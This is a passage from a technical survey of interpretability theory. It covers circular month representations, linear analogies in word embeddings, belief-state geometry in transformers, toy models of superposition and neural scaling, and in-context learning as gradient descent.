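where $g$ is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on $t_i - t_j$. The symmetry assumed earlier for the months is now a consequence, and it extends to every seasonal word. With $N$ such words, the largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$, but deleting the months still changes only 144 entries. For large $N$ the deletion hardly affects the main eigenvectors. The limited number of dimensions matters too, because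 vectors with enough dimensions to match every entry of the table would reproduce the zeros as well.

To test this explanation, Karkada and colleagues built small tables from the twelve months and a few other words, again without the month-month entries. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The explanation therefore has to cite the seasonality of the vocabulary as a whole. The regular pattern among the months is real, but the circle would have formed without it. Backup heads cause a similar problem in circuit experiments, though here the backup is in the text. However, the experiment edited a table of counts, and nobody in this work trained a language model on text with the pairs of months removed.

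### Why analogies form parallelograms

Word embeddings are best known for their analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", so the four vectors form an approximate parallelogram. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this by the same method, using yes-or-no attributes instead of a position in time.

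In their model, each word has a list of attributes $\alpha^k$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, such as royal or not and female or not. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, where both values are equally common,

$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = \prod_k \big(1 + s_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k\big),$$

where $s_k$ is the strength of attribute $k$. Two royal words appear together more often than chance predicts, and a royal word and a common one less often. Taking the logarithm, which $M_{ij}$ closely approximates, turns the product into a sum:

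$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = \text{constant} + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\alpha_j^k, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}.$$

The sum is a dot product between vectors that list each word's attributes, each scaled by $\sqrt{\gamma_k}$. With the attributes in the order royal, female, "king" is $(1,-1)$, "man" is $(-1,-1)$ and "woman" is $(-1,1)$ before scaling. King minus man plus woman is then $(1,1)$, the vector for "queen".

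Without the logarithm, the product also contains terms for combinations of attributes. Multiplying royal by female gives $-1$ for "king", $1$ for "man", $-1$ for "woman" and $1$ for "queen". In this extra coordinate, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals $-3$, but "queen" is at $1$, so the four words no longer form a parallelogram. Consistent with this, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors based on the logarithm completed more analogies on Wikipedia than vectors based on the plain ratio, whose performance can fall as the number of dimensions grows.

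When Korchinski and colleagues removed the co-occurrences of the word pairs in a given kind of analogy, accuracy on that kind fell only slightly. As with the months, the relation between "king" and "queen" also shows up in how often each word occurs with the rest of the vocabulary. The model assumes that attributes act independently and that each word has one meaning, so it does not cover words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes arranged in a hierarchy.

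### Distance along the curve

Both theories predict a shape from the statistics of text. Modell and colleagues instead ask what we can infer about a concept from a given shape. They treat the concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the days of the year around a circle, and assume that each value corresponds to one direction in activation space. If the directions for two nearby values at distance $d$ have a cosine similarity of about $1 - c\,d^2$, their unit vectors are about $\sqrt{2c}\,d$ apart. Summing these small steps gives lengths along the curve that are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends.

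For the days of the year, estimated lengths along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Years failed the same test. Their representations in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. After replacing each year by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, Modell and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.99. They chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. Still, the uneven spacing counts against a strict version of the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume, in which any two neighbouring years are equally far apart.

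The two papers also suggest different reasons for the ripples. Modell and colleagues propose that ripples are useful because a curve that winds through more dimensions lets later layers compute more functions of the year with a weighted sum. Karkada and colleagues attribute the ripples to the faster waves in the statistics of text. Word embeddings favour the second explanation, since they have ripples but no later layers that could use them. Ripples may still be useful to a language model, but their usefulness is not needed to explain why they exist.

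### How Llama adds months

A model could use a circle of months to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by starting at August and moving halfway round. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle this way. GPT-2 has the circle but answered only 10 of 144 questions correctly, so having the circle is not enough to answer such questions well. Mistral 7B answered 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143.

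In these two models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the month's token to another month's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They concluded that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reached a different conclusion about a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found that to find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The addition happens at the last token of the prompt, in the MLP of layer 18. Swapping the starting month between two prompts just before this MLP changed the answer as expected in nearly every case. The success rate was about 80 percentage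 points lower when they made the swap just after the MLP, because the model had already combined the month with the number to be added.

Patching between tasks gave the best evidence. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the activations that carry the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. Questions whose answer was March led to 3 or 15, depending on the numbers in the question. A calculation on a circle of twelve months would have lost this difference, since 3 and 15 are the same point on it. Even for questions that the model got wrong, patching recovered the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October, for example) in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to find the month.

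Circles do take part in the addition, but they have the periods of decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for Fourier features on ordinary sums and found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing these features also changed the answers to questions about months, although the changes had to be ten times the features' normal size. Switching off just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

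The two sets of experiments are compatible. Engels and colleagues intervened at the month's own token and showed that later layers use the circle there to identify the month, but not that those layers add by rotation. Similarly, a person can read eight o'clock from a clock face and then add six in decimal. At the last token, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete.

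A circle of months is weak evidence that a language model calculates modulo 12, because the seasonal pattern of text would produce the circle even if the model never had to add months. In a small network trained only on modular addition, only the task and the training can account for the waves, so they are evidence about how the network solves the task. Intervening on a language model's circle can show that the model uses it. Finding out what for requires interventions where the calculation happens, chosen so that the rival methods would give different answers.

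Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that involve counting forwards. They did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and the circle that appears in layers 22 to 25 may play a part in that step.

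## How optimal prediction shapes the representation of a hidden process

A word embedding gives each word one vector, whatever came before it. A language model also has to use the earlier text, and often has to infer from it something the text never states, such as who is speaking. Theorists study a simple version of this problem with hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

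Such an observer can do no better than assign a probability to each hidden state and revise these probabilities after every token. Together, the probabilities make up the observer's belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that transformers trained on the tokens would arrange their activations in the same pattern as the belief states.

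### Two hidden coins

Suppose someone out of sight tosses one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. After each toss, the person swaps coins with probability 0.1. The hidden state is which coin is in use.

At first both coins are equally likely. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that it came from coin A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

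Allowing for a swap, the probability that the next toss uses coin A is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, so the belief has risen from 0.5. A second heads would raise it to 0.84, and tails would lower it to 0.43. The order of the tosses matters, since tails followed by heads gives 0.57.

In general, let $\eta$ be the row of current probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. The new belief state is

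$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line segment. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty.

### What an optimal predictor has to remember

One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees either 01 or 10 should give the next token an even chance of being 0 or 1. But if the next token is 0, the one after it must be 0 if the observer first saw 01, and 1 if the observer first saw 10.

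Suppose a predictor reads one token at a time and keeps only an internal state. If it were in the same state after 01 and 10, it would also be in the same state after 010 and 100, and its prediction would be wrong for at least one of them. The loss is lowest only when every prediction equals the true probability, so an optimal predictor of this kind must be in different states after any two histories that give different probabilities for future tokens. If the hidden Markov model has no redundant states, different belief states give different probabilities for future tokens, so the predictor's internal state must determine the belief state. This argument doesn't depend on the mechanism inside the predictor.

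The argument applies directly to recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a state they update at each token. A transformer can instead use attention to return to earlier tokens and recompute what it needs, so Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They hypothesize that the information is present somewhere in the layers at each position.

The argument also doesn't determine the format in which a network stores its beliefs. A network could store the belief 0.74 as the number itself, as the logarithm of the odds, or in any other code that gives different beliefs different activations. A linear probe recovers only the first exactly. The architecture gives some reason to expect logarithms, because the softmax at the output turns weighted sums of the last activations into probabilities, so those sums must be log-probabilities, up to a constant.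 Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts one hidden process perfectly without storing its belief states linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require linear storage. Training produces it, but may not always do so, since *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved representations of language models' beliefs about numerical data.

### A fractal in 64 dimensions

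Shai and colleagues' main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each state usually emits its own token, and the process usually stays in the same state. Each token maps the triangle of beliefs onto a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Applying these three maps repeatedly produces nested copies of the triangle, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

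They trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its 64-dimensional final activations for all possible inputs. Linear regression from the activations to the correct belief states found a plane on which the activations closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of searching a large space for a given shape.

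Mess3 has a weakness as a test, however. Its next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so any network that predicts the next token well must have the belief information at its output. A second process avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits followed by a third that indicates whether they differ. Distances between the correct belief states explained 95% of the variance in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token probabilities explained 31%. Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all layers to find this geometry, since no single layer contained it. The final layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token.

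### What attention does to the ideal

The exact update is sequential, since the belief after three tosses depends on the belief after two. A single layer of attention instead adds up contributions from all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived a version of the update that fits this restriction:

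$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ the token at position $s$. Each token contributes the shift it would cause if it were the only token observed.

With the two coins, the latest heads contributes a shift of 0.24. A heads one toss earlier contributes 0.192, because the chance of a swap multiplies the shift by 0.8 at each toss. Two heads in a row give $0.5 + 0.24 + 0.192 \approx 0.93$, but the exact belief is 0.84. Three give 1.09, which is too large to be a probability. Adding the shifts separately distorts the geometry, and a later step has to correct it.

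For Mess3, the shift is multiplied by $1-3x$ at each step, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted that attention weights would fall by the same factor with each step of distance, and that the vectors attention adds for the three tokens would point towards the corners of the triangle. One-layer transformers matched both predictions. After attention, their activations formed the distorted fractal that the formula gives, and the MLP then reshaped it to nearly match the ideal one.

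When $x$ is above one third, the factor is negative, so a token's contribution should change sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions, while those with two heads, whose vectors pointed in opposite directions, learned the correct geometry.

In this case, the levels of analysis constrain one another tightly enough to give quantitative predictions, whereas Marr thought the constraints were only loose. The computational level specifies the quantity to compute, the architecture limits how a layer can compute it, and together they predict the steps of the computation. However, the theory predicts the wrong sign for the token embeddings at the first two positions and doesn't explain how the MLP makes its correction. Piotrowski and colleagues also leave open why gradient descent finds this solution.

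### Several processes at once

Two hidden coins have four joint states, so a belief about them generally takes three numbers, but two are enough if the observer's beliefs about the coins are independent. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five three-state processes whose outputs they merged into single tokens, so that nothing in a token revealed its five parts. A representation of all joint states would vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only $5 \times 2 = 10$. They proved that separate beliefs lose no information as long as each token updates the five independently. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, and the five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular planes.

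Optimal prediction alone does not explain this, because a network can predict optimally with either representation. In a further experiment, random tokens sometimes replaced the real ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are real, so its beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and representing them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, the activations expanded into more dimensions only later, as training continued to lower the loss. Because the early representation is not optimal, the architecture or the course of training must explain it. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, though larger ones showed it less clearly.

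*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri et al., 2026) extended the result to agents that respond to each other's actions. If the observer sees all the actions, its beliefs about the agents still stay separate. In a game of "telephone", where each agent passes its output to the next, beliefs about $N$ agents need at most $8N$ dimensions instead of $9^N - 1$ (40 instead of 59,048 for five agents). The number of dimensions that trained transformers used grew as expected for separate beliefs. In another example, with two noisy agents, hiding one agent's actions raised the number of dimensions an ideal observer needs from 8 to about 22, because the hidden actions entangle the two beliefs. Transformers trained on data without those actions also used more dimensions.

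### Decodable but unused

A network may not use a belief state that a probe can read from its activations. Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that they had not tested whether theirs did. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They used the regression to change an activation so that it would express a different belief, then compared the network's next prediction with the correct one for that belief. The ordinary regression had recovered the triangle almost perfectly, but changes along its directions had virtually no effect on the predictions.

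The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can receive an enormous weight. One direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. With a suitable penalty, the regression found different directions, and changes along these shifted the predictions mostly as they should. So did directions that Emneby and colleagues trained for their effect on the output.

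The objection holds against the original probe, but not against the claim that the network uses belief information. The directions that affected the output gave a visibly distorted triangle, with about 40 times the error of the original, so some of the fractal's sharpness came from directions with no effect on the output. Because these interventions took place at the end of the network, where the activations feed only into the output, they could not show that the network uses one belief to compute the next.

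Ehrlich and colleagues inserted beliefs from a different sequence into the part of the activations that represented one agent. This moved the predictions roughly 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new beliefs, though the method didn't work for every process they tried.

### Language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on these processes and had to infer them from the prompt. Linear probes at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the belief states. For two of the four families of processes, this was more than the correct next-token probabilities could explain.

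Balcells and colleagues intervened using a map fitted from beliefs to activations, which avoids the inflated weights of an ordinary probe. Replacing the beliefs at the last ten positions moved the predictions towards those for the new belief, while substituting a random belief did not have this effect. But next-token probabilities are weighted sums of the belief's components, so changing only the part of the belief that determines those probabilities could account for the shift.

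Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, are more sceptical. In Qwen-3-1.7B, they could decode belief states from the earliest layers, but for one kind of process, even replacing the whole activation in those layers failed to change the prediction as expected. In OLMo-2-1B, such replacements failed altogether. Among the candidates they derived from practical algorithms, statistics of the last few tokens had the strongest causal effect. They concluded that the models approximate optimal prediction from a limited window instead of updating a belief token by token.

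These findings conflict less than they seem to. In many processes, older tokens matter less and less, so a calculation from recent tokens can come close to the full belief state, and a probe would have trouble telling them apart. Balcells and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this. On their four main examples, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that uses only the last 4 to 11 tokens. They also found that later layers often restored the original prediction after an early intervention. Later layers can draw on the prompt again, so they don't have to rely on a belief stored in an early layer.

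Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) created text with a known hidden state by pushing a language model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one could change only to a neighbour. A small transformer trained on this text tracked the hidden direction, with a probe explaining 49% of the variance in the ideal beliefs. A control trained on text where the direction jumped at random reached 41%, so most of this success didn't depend on learning the ring.

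The difference was clearer in the average activations for the eight directions, which contained a circle in the right order. That order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, and the control had no such circle. Like the circle of months, this is an arrangement of the hidden states themselves, not of beliefs about them. Since the directions were unrelated, the order must have come from the sequence in which they appeared.

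In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes that might represent beliefs about ordinary text. Five of the 13 candidates predicted the next token better than any single feature in their group did. Steering supported only one of these five, which scored 0.42, but a randomly assembled group scored 0.36.

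## Which arrangement of features minimises the loss when features outnumber dimensions

Researchers who search language models with sparse autoencoders assume that a layer stores many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as a mention of a dog, that has its own direction in activation space. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. This overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

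Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used a very small network to study when this cost is worth paying. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each feature is present with probability $p$, in which case its value is uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise its value is 0. The network compresses the list into a vector $h$ with only $m$ dimensions and then tries to restore it:

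$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the direction of feature $i$. The loss is the squared error of $\hat x$, where errors on important features can count for more.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose that there are two equally important features and a single dimension. One option is to store the first feature exactly and drop the second. The best constant output for the second is then its mean, $p/2$, and the expected loss is its variance:

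$$\frac p3 - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is present, with value 0.6, the outputs are 0.6 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.6) = 0$, which are both correct. If the second is also present, with value 0.2, the outputs are 0.4 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. Both features are present with probability $p^2$, and the square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the two errors give an expected loss of $p^2/3$.

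| $p$ | Drop one feature | Store both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 4/7 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 |
| 0.9 | 0.0975 | 0.2700 |

Storing both features in the one dimension is better than dropping one when $p$ is below 4/7. Dropping a feature adds to the loss whenever that feature is present, whereas sharing the dimension adds to it only when both are present, which is much less common if features are rare. The ReLU is essential because, without it, either feature appearing alone would produce a negative output for the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out a similar example in which every feature is either 0 or 1. The best linear readout leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

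The calculation compares only two candidates, and neither is necessarily the true minimum. For example, at $p = 4/7$, making both weights about 6% larger reduces the loss from sharing from 0.109 to 0.105. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath calculated the loss for every pair of weights in a version without the bias $b$. When both features are common and important, the best weights in that version are nearly equal, at about $1/\sqrt2$ each, so the network stores roughly the average of the two features. This gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Dropping one feature gives the same loss if a bias can supply that feature's mean, but a loss of $p/3$ without a bias.

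### Phases and polygons

The choice also depends on how important each feature is. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, sharing gives a loss of $(1+I)p^2/6$ and dropping the second gives a loss of $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. At $p = 0.5$, sharing is better only if the second feature is at least two-thirds as important as the first. At $p = 0.1$, the second feature needs to be only about 6% as important.

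Plotting the candidate arrangement with the lowest loss for each combination of importance and $p$ gives a phase diagram with three regions. The second feature is not represented in one region, shares the dimension in another, and has the dimension to itself in the third. The boundaries are sharp because the best arrangement switches where two loss curves cross, although the lowest loss changes continuously. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point and found much the same regions, with some blurring where all three meet.

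With more dimensions, the features form regular shapes. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension as

$$\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all features, including feature $i$. A feature with a dimension to itself has a share of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has a share of 1/2. Three unit vectors at 120° in a plane have pairwise dot products of −1/2, so each has a share of $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$. The measured shares clustered at these values and at those for the tetrahedron (3/4), the pentagon (2/5) and the square antiprism (3/8).

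The triangle works like the opposite pair. If only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the negative outputs for the other two. But if all three are present with equal values, their vectors sum to zero, and the network gives the same output as it would for an empty input. When features are so rare that two seldom occur together, minimising the loss mostly means spreading the directions so that few pairs have positive dot products. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of arranging mutually repelling electrons on a sphere.

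The shapes also lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes only with others in its own group. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that features must divide into such groups if the features' shares of the dimensions add up to the full number of dimensions. The proof assumes this condition, which trained toy networks come close to meeting.

### Neurons that respond to several features

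Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In the first toy model, rotating all the directions together leaves every output unchanged, so individual coordinates have no special role and the model cannot show polysemanticity directly. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer. When features were common, each neuron responded to a single feature, but as features became rarer, more neurons responded to several.

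The first part of this explanation is the loss comparison, which shows why a network does better by storing more features than it has neurons. That part depends on the loss and on how often features occur together. The second part is a counting argument. If there are more stored features than neurons, and each feature activates at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to more than one feature. This is an explanation by constraint, since it holds however the network was trained.

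However, a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular. Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which there were at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and regularisation or noise kept them there. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found minima both with and without polysemantic neurons. The kind a network reached depended on the course of training.

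### Width and the loss of language models

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size, a regularity known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is one reason for this. They used nearly the same toy model, but made some features more frequent than others and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, the networks stored mainly the most frequent features, and the loss depended on the total frequency of the rest. With negative weight decay, which pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, they stored all the features. The loss then fell in proportion to $1/m$ unless the frequencies were very uneven.

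Geometry explains the $1/m$. For $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the average squared dot product between different vectors is at least

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}.$$

For the triangle, the bound is 1/4, the square of −1/2. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, it is close to $1/m$. Squared error grows with squared overlaps, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss from interference.

To test this on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the final weight matrix, which turns activations into token scores. Across four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

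These results fit the theory well, but they also fit other explanations. Random directions have the same average squared overlap of $1/m$, so the measurement shows that the directions are crowded but not that training has found an especially good arrangement. Liu and colleagues mention another theory that also predicts a loss proportional to $1/m$, though it mainly concerns networks with more parameters than they need. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two effects are similar in size, but they have no formula for the effect of depth. A more informative test would be to change only the width or only the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

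Guo, Liu and Gore (September 2026) showed in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* that even the toy model does not always store every feature. They trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were present on average. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length while the rest had vectors of almost zero length, although the features were statistically identical. Wider networks stored more features, until all of them were stored. The number of stored features always exceeded the width, so superposition occurred both when the networks stored only some features and when they stored all of them.

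The transition comes from the same trade-off as in the case of two features. The cost of dropping a feature does not depend on the width, but the cost of storing it falls as the width grows. If $E$ features are present on average, Guo and colleagues estimate that the critical width grows as

$$m^* \sim E\log\frac nE.$$

Below this threshold, the loss depends only weakly on width, and above it the $1/m$ law applies. The derivation treats interference as Gaussian noise, and its predictions agreed closely with the trained networks. But it predicts only how many features a network stores. Since the features are interchangeable, no comparison of losses can explain why a network stores one feature rather than another. The explanation must come from the starting weights or from chance events during training.

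A separate proof makes the estimate more plausible. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) examines when the toy model's formula can recover which features are present, if each feature is either 0 or 1. For suitably spread directions and random inputs, the formula succeeds with high probability when the expected number of features present is up to about $m/\log n$. This is close to the condition that Guo and colleagues found for storing everything. Recovery can succeed on every possible input only if the number present is at most about $\sqrt m$.

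### From the lowest loss to the learned arrangement

We can know which arrangement is best without knowing whether training reaches it, as with the proof that waves maximise the margin in modular addition. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) examined two-dimensional networks in which exactly one feature is present at a time. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero. With six features, a pentagon that leaves out one feature has a loss of 0.069, compared with 0.048 for the hexagon. In experiments, training often stayed near a worse polygon for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped. If a run ended on such a plateau, the minimum-loss argument would not predict its final arrangement.

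McGrath's calculation also suggests that the range of starting weights leading to the global minimum can be much smaller than the range leading to a worse local minimum. The published shapes also partly reflect selection. To obtain clean pentagons, Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. For the small networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, they trained 1,000 at each setting and showed the best. They report that typical solutions were often similar, but the pictures are better evidence about the optimum than about an ordinary training run.

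The optimal arrangement can depend on the loss function. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest, but with the fourth power of the error, it handled all of them approximately, using five to seven neurons for each. Four errors of 1/2 add as much to the loss as one error of 1 when squared, but only a quarter as much when raised to the fourth power, so the second loss favours spreading errors out. This task requires computing new values; when the network only has to store features, squared error already makes features share dimensions. The activation function matters too, since the phase diagrams looked quite different when Redwood Research repeated them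 with other activation functions.

The best arrangement also depends on which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to share a dimension in opposite directions, while features that usually occur together tend to be perpendicular if there is room. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead an agent that collects its own training data. The agent chooses between two actions and stores three features in two dimensions. If it always takes the first action, features 1 and 2 never occur together, so the best code for that data gives them the same direction. They do occur together under the second action, where that code causes large errors. The second action therefore earns −0.5, compared with 0 for the first, and the agent keeps avoiding it. With the code that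 is optimal for the second action's data, that action would earn 0.5.

### Features outside the toy model

In the toy model, researchers choose the features, make them independent and train the network only to reproduce them. A language model has to predict text, and nobody has a list of its features. Some are not single directions, as the circle of months shows. Months also occur together in a regular pattern, so they are not independent. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspected that the polygons were partly specific to their model.

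The general trade-off is more likely to carry over than the polygons are, because it requires only that dimensions are limited, features are rarely active together and the model has some way to filter out interference. Tokens come closest to meeting these conditions. Their number is known, vocabularies often have more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions to represent them, and only one token comes next at any position. For more abstract features, researchers usually use sparse autoencoders to estimate both the number of features and their directions. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of many directions, so finding such directions is weak evidence that the model uses them.

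## Whether transformers learn from prompt examples by gradient descent

A language model can improve at a task from examples in its prompt, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. In an example from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

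In 2022, several groups proposed that in-context learning works by gradient descent, as ordinary training does. On this hypothesis, the transformer's activations encode a small model of the examples in the prompt, and successive layers improve it by gradient steps.

### Learning a line from a prompt

Most of the evidence comes from linear regression. For each prompt, the experimenter draws a hidden vector $w$ at random and lists $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, sometimes with added noise. The prompt ends with a query $x_q$, and the transformer has to predict $w\cdot x_q$. Training minimises the average squared error over many prompts. Because $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, the transformer must infer $w$ from the pairs.

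Suppose that a one-dimensional prompt contains the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and asks for the answer at 3. To solve this by gradient descent, start from $w=0$ and reduce the loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

The gradient at $w=0$ is $-(1\times 2 + 2\times 4) = -10$. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves $w$ to 1, which predicts 3. The gradient there is −5, so a second step moves $w$ to 1.5, which predicts 4.5. Each further step halves the remaining distance to $w=2$, the least-squares solution, which predicts 6.

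For any number of dimensions, one step of size $\eta$ from zero gives $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction is

$$w\cdot x_q = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

An attention head can compute exactly this sum if it omits the softmax, a simplification known as linear attention. The head takes the dot product of the query $x_q$ with each $x_i$, multiplies it by $\eta y_i$, and adds up the results. In the example, it computes $0.1\times(2\times 3 + 4\times 6) = 3$. With the softmax, the head would return a weighted average of the values, which would not match the sum exactly.

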